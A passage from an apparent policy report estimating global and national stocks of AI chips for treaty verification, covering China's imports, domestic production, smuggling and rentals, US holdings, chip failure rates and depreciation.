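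Even for Nvidia, the data begin only in 2022. The missing sales are probably a small share of the total. Epoch AI recorded sales of about 280,000 H100-equivalents for all of 2022, or 1.4 per cent of the 20 million, and sales in earlier years were probably smaller still. But if 280,000 H100-equivalents from before the records began were still working, they could together reach the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about an hour.

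Whether secret government purchases appear in the total depends on who made the chips. If a defence ministry buys Nvidia chips through a contractor, Nvidia still books the revenue and the chips enter the world total, probably under "Other". If a state-owned factory makes chips for the same ministry and publishes no accounts, the chips are left out because there is no revenue figure to divide by a price. Estimates of memory supply might reveal such production if the factory bought its memory abroad, but not if the state also made the memory.

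## Estimating national holdings from trade and smuggling records

A national total is harder to establish than a world total, because makers' sales records don't show which country each chip ends up in. Customs records track goods across borders, but according to World Trade Atlas, a trade-data site, their product codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. Epoch AI has nevertheless estimated national shares by combining customs records with data on domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Lists of known computing clusters are less complete for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

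### What counts as China's computing power

Chinese companies get computing power by importing chips legally, buying smuggled ones, buying Chinese-made ones, and renting chips in data centres abroad. The table gives an estimate of each, in H100-equivalents, for roughly the end of 2025. The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and the others from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology.

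| Quantity | Estimate | 90% range | Running total | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 0.46 million | Sellers' accounts |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 1.36 million | Company reports and analysts' estimates |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 2.02 million | Court cases and press investigations |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.05 million | Known foreign clusters, plus an allowance for unknown ones |

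ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is lower, so its own total is 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Nick Corvino's ChinaTalk article the next day also arrived at about 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing China's AI industry needs. The two writers compared numbers only after they had finished, though Corvino concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

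An official Chinese figure may offer another check. A reader's comment under the first article cites a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP). If the figure refers to 16-bit speed, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. That is more than the table's total for legal and Chinese-made chips, but less than the total with smuggled chips included.

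Epoch AI's ownership data attribute only about 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China, which *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes as just over 5 per cent of the computing power sold worldwide. The figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by mainland Chinese customers, but not smuggled chips, rented chips or chips from smaller Chinese makers. ChinaTalk's figures for the same categories add up to 1.16 million, but most of them come from Epoch AI, so the match is not independent confirmation. The customs-based share is about twice as high, perhaps partly because China's import records include some smuggled servers.

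*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, projected a much larger number: 4.6 million AI chips in China by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented ones. CSIS counted chips, not computing power. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips also total about 4.4 million, but those chips together are only as fast as 1.4 million H100s. By CSIS's count, China had about a quarter of the two countries' combined chips.

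### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest of the four to estimate, because the sellers are public companies. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of its time. When US export controls barred it, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips. The US government barred those a year later, and Nvidia then sold a much slower chip, the H20, until April 2025. From late 2022, a chip's model therefore shows whether Nvidia made it for China. ChinaTalk's main uncertainty is about the earlier A100s, which Nvidia sold worldwide.

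ChinaTalk counts almost 2 million legally imported chips, three quarters of them H20s. Together the chips amount to only 460,000 H100-equivalents because an H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's speed. But the H20 has fast, plentiful memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running trained models. Under a limit expressed in H100-equivalents, the 1.5 million H20s would count as only 224,000 chips.

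China's legal chip imports may have risen in 2026, when the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its faster H200 there. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March and was waiting for Beijing to approve the imports. If all of them were delivered, they would have increased China's legal imports by more than half.

### Chips made in China

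Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 (90 per cent interval: 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 in 2025 (450,000 to 620,000).

These intervals look narrow compared with the disagreement among the analysts Epoch AI relies on. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips and 653,000 of the newer 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. SemiAnalysis's total is only 15 per cent higher, but it includes far more 910Cs, which are more than twice as fast as 910Bs. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, SemiAnalysis's projection comes to about 550,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's to about 390,000. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed.

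Nine smaller makers add about 200,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count. They have sold nearly 1.2 million chips, but the average one is about a sixth as fast as an H100. Estimates for these companies can improve quickly once they publish accounts. ChinaTalk counts 170,000 Cambricon chips. Epoch AI started from the unit sales in Cambricon's annual report, removed the cheap chips for small devices, and arrived at about 135,000 for 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk expects more such detail as other Chinese chipmakers prepare to go public. It also questions whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds in practice.

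"Made in China" is a loose description. Until the US tightened its controls, Huawei bought the central piece of silicon for many of its chips from TSMC in Taiwan, and it imported their memory. A count of finished Huawei chips therefore includes parts that a count of Chinese factory output would miss.

Estimates differ on whether Huawei's output is growing in 2026. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make twice as many 910Cs as in 2025. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. At 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than Epoch AI's figure for 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks this could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

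### Estimates of smuggling

The best-known early estimate is by Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 20,000 to 800,000. They multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one sold. Journalists had counted the sellers fairly well. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores. Sales per seller were far less clear. Epoch AI, which reuses the method, assumes a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller a year.

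ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and built its own simulation for 2025. It estimates 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 and 452,000 for the two years combined. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate by 30 per cent, from 240,000, after US prosecutors announced a single large case. It counts every chip in the CNAS estimate as an H100, although CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s. Epoch AI converts the same CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents.

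Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with publicly alleged diversions of chips from the legal supply chain to smugglers, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all diverted chips, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. This method gives a median of 530,000. The second method follows CNAS in estimating sales on the Chinese grey market, adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and gives about 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two into its estimate of 660,000.

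Much of the uncertainty comes from the assumed detection rate, which nobody has measured for AI chips. Epoch AI drew partly on research into tax evasion, where the rate is about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where it is 33 per cent. Its two methods gave similar results, which is mildly reassuring, but both use data from several of the same press investigations. The same chips probably appear once when they leave the supply chain and again when a dealer sells them.

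SemiAnalysis has since published a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which reports data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At Parshall's figure of 26 kilowatts for 16 H100s, this is enough electricity for about 920,000 H100s. The total in H100-equivalents could be higher, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The Tom's Hardware headline *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a maximum of 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip.

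| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Scher and colleagues | To November 2025 | None | 100,000–1 million H100s |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None |

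The estimates cover different periods, so they rise from top to bottom partly because smuggling continued. Even so, each of the two simulations that run to the end of 2025 has an upper limit more than five times its lower limit.

Trade statistics offer evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on informers or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so an importer there has less reason to disguise them than an exporter in Malaysia. However, trading partners' records often differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a third port. The comparison also misses servers that importers did not declare to Chinese customs.

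### Court cases and missing chips

The largest prosecution is of three people connected to Supermicro, an American server maker. The indictment accuses them of conspiring to ship servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. It is less certain how many reached China. Epoch AI reads the indictment as specifying $510 million of servers that arrived in April and May 2025, while FDD gives $150 million for the same two months. The prosecutors also allege that most of the servers went on to China, because the company that ordered them could not have stored or used so many. Epoch AI therefore assumes in its model that between half and all of the servers reached China.

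Most other cases are tiny by comparison. In the Hao Global case, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. The Janford Realtor case involved 400 A100s, equivalent to about 126 H100s in computing power.

Another large smuggling allegation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The 50,000 missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the chips may be somewhere other than China, so Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled. Inspectors checking a baseline declaration would likewise compare purchase records with the chips on site.

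Proven cases set a lower bound on smuggling, because the courts deal only with smugglers who were caught. Investigations also take time. In the Supermicro case, the US government stopped some shipments long before it announced charges. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, says its own count is almost certainly too low, because it used six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents.

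Adding up allegations gives a larger number, but that number is not a strict minimum. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 per cent of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list, and no court has established how many of those chips reached China. Epoch AI still considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, because so much smuggling goes undetected.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. He also said that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres.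 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls.

Huang's testimony suggests a baseline could not rely on manufacturers' records alone. Nvidia has better sales records than any outside researcher, but by his account it was still learning from the press about companies that Megaspeed may have worked with.

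### Chips rented abroad

Renting is probably China's largest source of computing power, and it is the hardest to measure. Chinese developers can use chips in Malaysia or the United States over the internet without importing them. US export controls generally permitted this until November 2026.

ChinaTalk began with data centres abroad that Chinese companies had built or were known to use. The largest was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and Oracle. ChinaTalk assigned each data centre a range of possible sizes and multiplied the result to allow for rentals it had not found. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would say. The market is large enough to fit the estimate of about a million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million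 sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent commercially.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This objection seems weak when thousands of chips are in one building, because a developer in Beijing can start and supervise the job remotely.

Smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's computing power, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). The figures in the table above imply a share of about 55 per cent.

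A baseline depends on whether a country's total includes the chips it rents. The Johor cluster is in Malaysia, and a Malaysian declaration would presumably list it. If China also declared it, the world total would count the same chips twice, and if neither country did, the total would omit them. Renters can also lose access quickly, since the owner or its government can cut off a foreign customer. Chips in China would stay available to Chinese developers even if relations collapsed.

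On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule on rented computing power that it said would stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion.

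"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If each ran at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, they could complete 6.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days, more than six times the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

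Licence applications could give the US government its first systematic record of large Chinese rentals, but they would not reveal smaller ones. The rule counts data centres together if they operate as a linked group, but a company that rented 700 H100s at each of 100 unconnected sites would apparently stay below the threshold while using 70,000 chips.

### American holdings

The United States has far more computing power than China, and most of it belongs to companies that publish accounts. If 72 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 went to the US, the country held about 14.4 million. CSIS projected 14.3 million for the same date, but it counted chips available to American companies, including chips located in other countries, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

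Little is public about military and classified holdings, and the US government publishes no count of the AI chips in its classified facilities. One large system that is well documented is the El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which the government uses to simulate nuclear weapons. Epoch AI notes that it contains about 44,500 AMD MI300A chips, each roughly as fast on paper as an H100. The Defense Department also buys cloud services, including for classified work, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The ownership data list the chips that provide these services under the cloud companies' names.

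A foreign government could estimate how many chips American companies had bought, but could not check where all of them were or who was using them. It cannot demand customer lists from Nvidia or Google, as US authorities can. Customs records would not cover chips made and installed inside the United States. A chip in a commercial data centre could switch from civilian to military work without changing owner or location.

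The same percentage error hides more chips in the American stock because that stock is larger. One per cent of the American total of 14.4 million H100-equivalents is 144,000, slightly more than all the chips in the alleged Supermicro scheme, compared with 20,000 for the roughly 2 million in China. If an agreement accepted the same percentage error from both countries, the United States could hide about seven times as much computing power as China.

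## Failure records and the physical life of AI chips

Large operators do not publish how many of their AI chips fail permanently each year, so researchers have to infer the number, mostly from logs of interrupted computing jobs.

### Interrupted jobs, faults and dead chips

An annual failure rate is the number of failures in a year divided by the number of chips in service. If 40 of 1,000 chips fail in a year, the rate is 4 per cent. The rate usually changes as chips age. Manufacturing defects cause a burst of failures in the first weeks or months, then the rate stays low for some years and rises again when parts begin to wear out.

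Early failures seem to be common in AI chips. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous online compilation, reports that Microsoft found defects in 10 per cent of the servers in a new cluster of more than 24,000 A100s, including servers that only ran too slowly. A companion page, *GPU Useful Life*, cites a claim by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that 15 per cent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have to go back to the manufacturer. Operators can catch such defects by testing new machines, so these figures are weak evidence of how long the remaining chips last.

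The definition of a failure also varies between records. Often only the computing job fails. The chips in a large training run work in step, so a fault in one can stop them all. Meta (2025) describes how its engineers diagnose the fault, choose healthy servers and restart the job from a saved copy.

Other faults disable a chip until someone resets or repairs it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. A small control processor on an Nvidia chip stopped responding, and the server was out of use for 23 hours until staff rebooted it.

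Memory faults can be temporary or permanent. Recent Nvidia chips have spare rows of memory and switch to a spare when a row goes bad, so a chip can lose many rows and keep working. Once the spares run out, the operator may have to replace the chip.

Because many faults are temporary, jobs fail far more often than chips die. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 A100s, it had to restart the job more than 105 times, or once every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That is more than 60 restarts per 100 chips a year, far above the rate at which A100s die.

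### Meta's Llama 3 training run

The most widely quoted failure rate for AI chips, about 9 per cent a year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' main memory. These 220 faults amount to 1.34 per 100 chips, and multiplying by 365/54 gives 9.1 per 100 chips a year. The 9 per cent figure appears in Shilov's Tom's Hardware article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. SpaceDaily later presented it as Meta's own finding, although Meta had published only the counts.

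Meta's table contains a small error. It lists the 148 faulty chips as 30.1 per cent of all interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35 per cent. The count is probably right, because the counts add up to 419 while the percentages add up to only 95 per cent. If the percentage were right instead, there would have been 126 faulty chips and the annual rate would be 8.2 per cent.

The choice of which faults to count matters more. The calculation treats all 220 faults as dead chips and leaves out 48 other interruptions that Meta traced to the chips, such as overheating and errors in their control processors. Including those would raise the rate to 11 per cent, while counting only the 148 faulty chips would lower it to 6 per cent.

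None of these figures measures the rate at which chips fail permanently. Meta's staff had to make only three significant interventions in the 54 days, which suggests that automatic resets cleared many of the faults. But well over three chips could have failed permanently, since software can drop a broken chip from a job for technicians to replace later. The permanent failure rate for this run was probably below 9 per cent, but Meta's data don't show how far below.

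Although the run lasted only 54 days, it covered about 2,400 chip-years of operation, so chance alone would move the annual failure rate by only about one percentage point either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the rate stays the same as chips age. Nvidia began shipping H100s in late 2022, so none of Meta's were more than two years old. Early failures may have raised the rate, and wear-out had probably not begun. Shilov multiplies the 9 per cent annual rate by three to get 27 per cent over three years. If the rate applies only to surviving chips, the loss is about a quarter.

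### Longer records from data centres

Meta also studied two research clusters with about 24,000 A100s for 11 months. According to the summary in *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, failures on the larger cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days, or roughly one to six per server a year. This sevenfold variation within one cluster is a good reason to distrust any rate measured over 54 days. Technicians replaced chips about three times as often in the larger cluster as in the smaller one, probably because the clusters ran different kinds of work.

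The same study found that a few bad servers can cause many failures. About 1.2 per cent of the larger cluster's servers failed repeatedly, and they were involved in 13 per cent of daily jobs. Chips caused the failures in 28 per cent of these servers, and ordinary memory, connectors and other parts caused the rest. A count of faults can therefore include the same bad chip several times.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher figure from IBM, which reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month and many cases needing vendor repair. The figure covers hardware in general, so it can't be converted into a failure rate for chips.

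The best evidence on permanent damage to H100s comes from Delta. Cui and colleagues followed 1,168 Nvidia chips there for 855 days, but the H100s among them were new and little used. A later analysis, which the anonymous compilation summarises, covered 608 H100s over 146 days. The H100s had uncorrectable memory errors at a rate of about one per chip every ten years of operation, 3.2 times the rate for A100s. This is partly because an H100 has more memory, and its error rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher. The chips' own recovery features dealt with 92 per cent of these errors.

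However, H100s ran out of spare memory rows eight times, which never happened to an A100 in 895 days. That is 3.3 cases per 100 chips a year, though with only eight events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.5. The H100s did better in other respects. Their control processors failed only three times, compared with thousands of failures among the A100s.

The smallest failure record covers the oldest chips. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2018, in mid-2024 and ran them as a cluster for a year. Epoch AI's figures show almost no growth in the stock of this generation after early 2021, so most of the chips were probably at least three years old when the test began.

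Resets fixed 50 of the cluster's 58 incidents that year. The other eight required new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one V100. Cao and colleagues divide all eight by 128 and report a failure rate of 6.25 per cent, but the rate for the AI chips alone was 0.8 per cent. With only one failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4 per cent. The researchers had also tested the chips beforehand and rejected weak ones. The cluster ran finished models, whereas training keeps chips working in step for weeks.

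### Titan and Summit

Supercomputers provide records that cover a machine's whole life. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran 18,688 Nvidia K20 chips for seven years until its retirement in August 2019, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019). Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 chip-years of its operation in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. The 30 per cent annual loss in *GATE* comes from their study, where chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing.

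The 30 per cent rate looks much too high as a measure of dead chips. Min (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, refers to records of more than 30,000 chips in Titan. Since the machine held 18,688 at a time, its operators must have installed at least 11,300 replacements. Across 100,000 chip-years, that is about 11 replacements per 100 chips a year. The 30 per cent rate may include faults that chips survived. A reader's notes on *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* list the failures as lost connections and memory errors, neither of which always destroys a chip.

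Even 11 per cent probably overstates ordinary wear. *GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on titan* reports that Titan's operators decided to replace about half of the chips after chip-related job failures rose sharply in 2015. According to the reader's notes, the cause was a failing resistor, a small part on the circuit board. Many of the replaced chips may still have been working. Titan's chips also failed more often where cooling was poor.

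A similar defect could affect a frozen stock of AI chips. If every chip of a popular model had the same weak part, much of the stock could fail within a year or two, which a constant failure rate would not predict.

Titan's successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024. In the essay *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke found no evidence that the laboratory had to buy another 27,000 to replace them. This makes a typical life of two or three years unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate failure rate. At 4 per cent a year, Summit would have needed about 6,500 new chips over six years, which could have arrived gradually without any public announcement. Goedecke also mentions an online comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20 per cent of its chips in six years, which, if true, is a rate below 4 per cent a year.

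The table compares the records that allow an annual rate for the chips themselves.

| Record | Chips | Period | Event counted | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Interruption from a faulty chip or its memory | 9.1 |
| Delta | 608 H100s | 146 days | Chip ran out of spare memory rows | 3.3 |
| Cao and colleagues | 128 V100s | 1 year | Chip replaced | 0.8 |
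| Titan | 18,688 K20s | About 6 years | Chip replaced | 11 |

Both records of actual replacements are unusual, because Cao and colleagues had removed weak chips in advance and Titan had a faulty part. For an ordinary fleet, an annual failure rate of a few per cent seems most likely. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* estimates 4 per cent, with a range of 2.5 to 6, but part of its argument is weak. It infers that 3 to 5 per cent of chips must fail each year because operators keep about 5 per cent as spares and need three to five days to replace a failed chip, but a reserve that operators can refill within days could cover a far higher failure rate.

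### Failures in a growing stock

Epoch AI estimated that failures had removed about 7 per cent of the installed capacity of Nvidia chips, or 27 per cent on pessimistic assumptions. The 7 per cent figure is low mostly because the chips were new, so it does not show that they are very durable.

If sales grow at a continuous rate *k* and chips fail at a constant rate *h*, the failed share of all the capacity ever sold is *h*/(*h* + *k*). Epoch AI found that the capacity of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019, which makes *k* about 0.83. The average unit of capacity was only 1.2 years old, so it had had little time to fail. A failure rate of 6 per cent a year gives a failed share of 6.7 per cent, and a rate of 30 per cent gives 26 per cent, both close to Epoch AI's figures. If sales had stopped, the 6 per cent rate would have removed about a quarter of the stock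 in five years.

Epoch AI's figures by chip generation show the same effect. The capacity of the generation that includes the V100 fell by about a quarter between late 2022 and late 2023. By the end of 2024 these chips made up only 2 per cent of Nvidia's total, so losing all of them would hardly have changed the total.

### Claims of very long and very short lives

Some operators report long chip lifespans. According to the anonymous compilation, Google still has TPUs in full use after seven or eight years, and Microsoft ran one older type of Nvidia chip for nine years and another for seven. Amazon has said it has not retired any of its servers that use the A100, a chip introduced in 2020.

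These statements show that chips can last eight years, but not how many do. Google could have lost half of its oldest TPUs and still be running the rest at full capacity. A server can also stay in service after technicians replace several of its chips. The companies have a financial interest in long lifespans too, because longer depreciation schedules raise their reported profits.

An unnamed person, whom an investor described as an architect at Google's parent company, Alphabet, made the opposite claim. Shilov reports the person as saying that a chip that is busy 60 to 70 per cent of the time usually lasts one or two years, and three at most. Shilov could not verify the person's identity but considered the claim plausible because modern AI chips give off 700 watts or more of heat.

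The Llama 3 run is hard to reconcile with this claim. If H100s failed at random after an average of two years, Meta would have lost about 1,200 of them in 54 days, but it recorded only 220 faults in the chips and their memory. A run on young chips would not reveal whether they might all wear out at around the same age. But the oldest H100s are now about four years old, and a wave of failures after three years would have been hard to miss. The anonymous source may have meant how soon chips become uneconomic, as the compilation suggests.

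The operators' statements deserve more weight because they come from named companies and fit the records from Summit and the second-hand V100s. Physical lives of six years or more therefore seem normal, at least for chips of those generations. Epoch AI more cautiously assumes three to six years for a typical chip.

### Repair and spare parts

If 4 per cent of an owner's chips failed each year after a halt in production, a 5 per cent reserve of spares would last about 15 months. After that, the owner would have to buy used chips or accept a smaller cluster.

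Other parts would be easier to obtain. Seven of the eight parts that Cao and colleagues replaced were ordinary processors and network cards, which a limit on AI chips would probably not cover. They had bought everything in the cluster second-hand, including the motherboards. Faults inside the chip are harder to repair because the main memory is in the same package as the processor, so technicians cannot simply swap it. Faults on the surrounding circuit board may be repairable. Titan's operators did one round of work on the boards and two on the mechanical assembly.

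Owners of hidden chips would also need their own repair staff, because they could hardly send a broken chip back to the manufacturer without revealing that they had it. Cao and colleagues ran their cluster without support from the manufacturer, but they warn that doing so takes in-house expertise and more work on monitoring and maintenance.

### Old, stored and liquid-cooled chips

There are almost no public records of how many AI chips fail after their sixth year. Titan and Summit closed at about that age, and the TPU statements include no numbers. *GPU Useful Life* cites opinions from an online discussion forum that chips could last at least ten years before parts such as capacitors wear out. The supply of spare memory rows could also limit a chip's life. The H100 has no more spare rows than the A100, despite having over twice as much memory, so its failure rate may rise as the spares run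 out.

No study has measured how well AI chips survive in storage. Titan's failures depended on heat, and a chip without power produces no heat, so storage may well extend a chip's life. A state that hid chips in a warehouse for ten years might find that most of them still worked.

Liquid-cooled systems have the shortest history. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which mostly run in liquid-cooled racks, went on sale in late 2024, so even the oldest have been in use for only about two years. Liquid removes heat better than air, which should help the chips last, but it adds the risk of leaks and pump failures. Chips of this generation already make up a large part of the stock an agreement would have to cover.

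## Depreciation, rental prices and the economic life of AI chips

Owners often retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more computation for the same money and electricity. Nvidia claims that Rubin, its newest generation, cuts the cost of running a trained model to as little as a tenth of what it is on Blackwell. That is the manufacturer's best case, but a much smaller gain would still give some owners a reason to replace their chips. A chip's economic life therefore depends on what other chips are for sale, and it can be much shorter than the chip's physical life.

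### When an owner retires a working chip

Once an owner has bought a chip, it is worth running as long as its revenue exceeds the cost of its power, cooling, space and upkeep, regardless of the purchase price.

An H100 passes this test easily. Actual transactions in mid-October 2026 averaged $2.74 an hour on an index cited in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). By Parshall's figures, an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.6 kilowatts, which costs 16 cents an hour if electricity is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If space, staff and repairs cost three times as much again, the total is about 65 cents, and the owner makes about $2.09 an hour. Both cost figures are assumptions, but they would have to be far too low to change the answer. With the other costs unchanged, electricity would need to cost almost $1.40 per kilowatt-hour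 before the chip lost money. An owner who rented the chip out only a quarter of the time would roughly break even.

It is harder to justify keeping an old chip where electricity is scarce. On its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Nvidia told investors that every data centre is short of power and that customers therefore choose chips by performance per watt. In a full data centre, an old chip is worth keeping only if it earns more than a new chip would in its place after deducting the cost of buying the new one.

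An owner short of power might scrap an H100 that still earns five times its running cost to make room for newer chips. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives September 2026 rents of $3.28 an hour for an H100 and $6.75 for a B200, a Blackwell chip. Suppose two B200s need as much power as three H100s. The B200s would bring in $13.50 an hour and the H100s $9.84. Over three years of continuous rental, the difference comes to about $48,000 for each B200. Epoch AI estimates the price of the similar B300 at $43,000 without the server and networking, so the swap would roughly break even in three years and pay well in five, if rents held.

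### Depreciation schedules

Companies don't publish when they retire their chips, but they do publish depreciation schedules, which spread the cost of equipment over its expected useful life. A $30,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses on a three-year schedule and $5,000 a year on a six-year one. The longer schedule raises reported profit in the early years, even though the company spent the same amount on the chip.

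Amazon has changed the period over which it depreciates servers four times since 2020. It went from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and from four to five in 2022. In January 2024 it extended the period to six years, which cut its depreciation costs by $900 million, according to TechFinitive's *Longer-lasting servers will save Amazon almost $1 billion*. In January 2025 it went back to five years for some of its servers and networking equipment.

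Google and Microsoft also extended their depreciation periods from three or four years to six. Meta went from four years to five and a half, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess*. Among cloud companies that specialise in AI, SiliconANGLE lists six years for CoreWeave, five for Lambda and four for Nebius, although all three rent out much the same kind of hardware.

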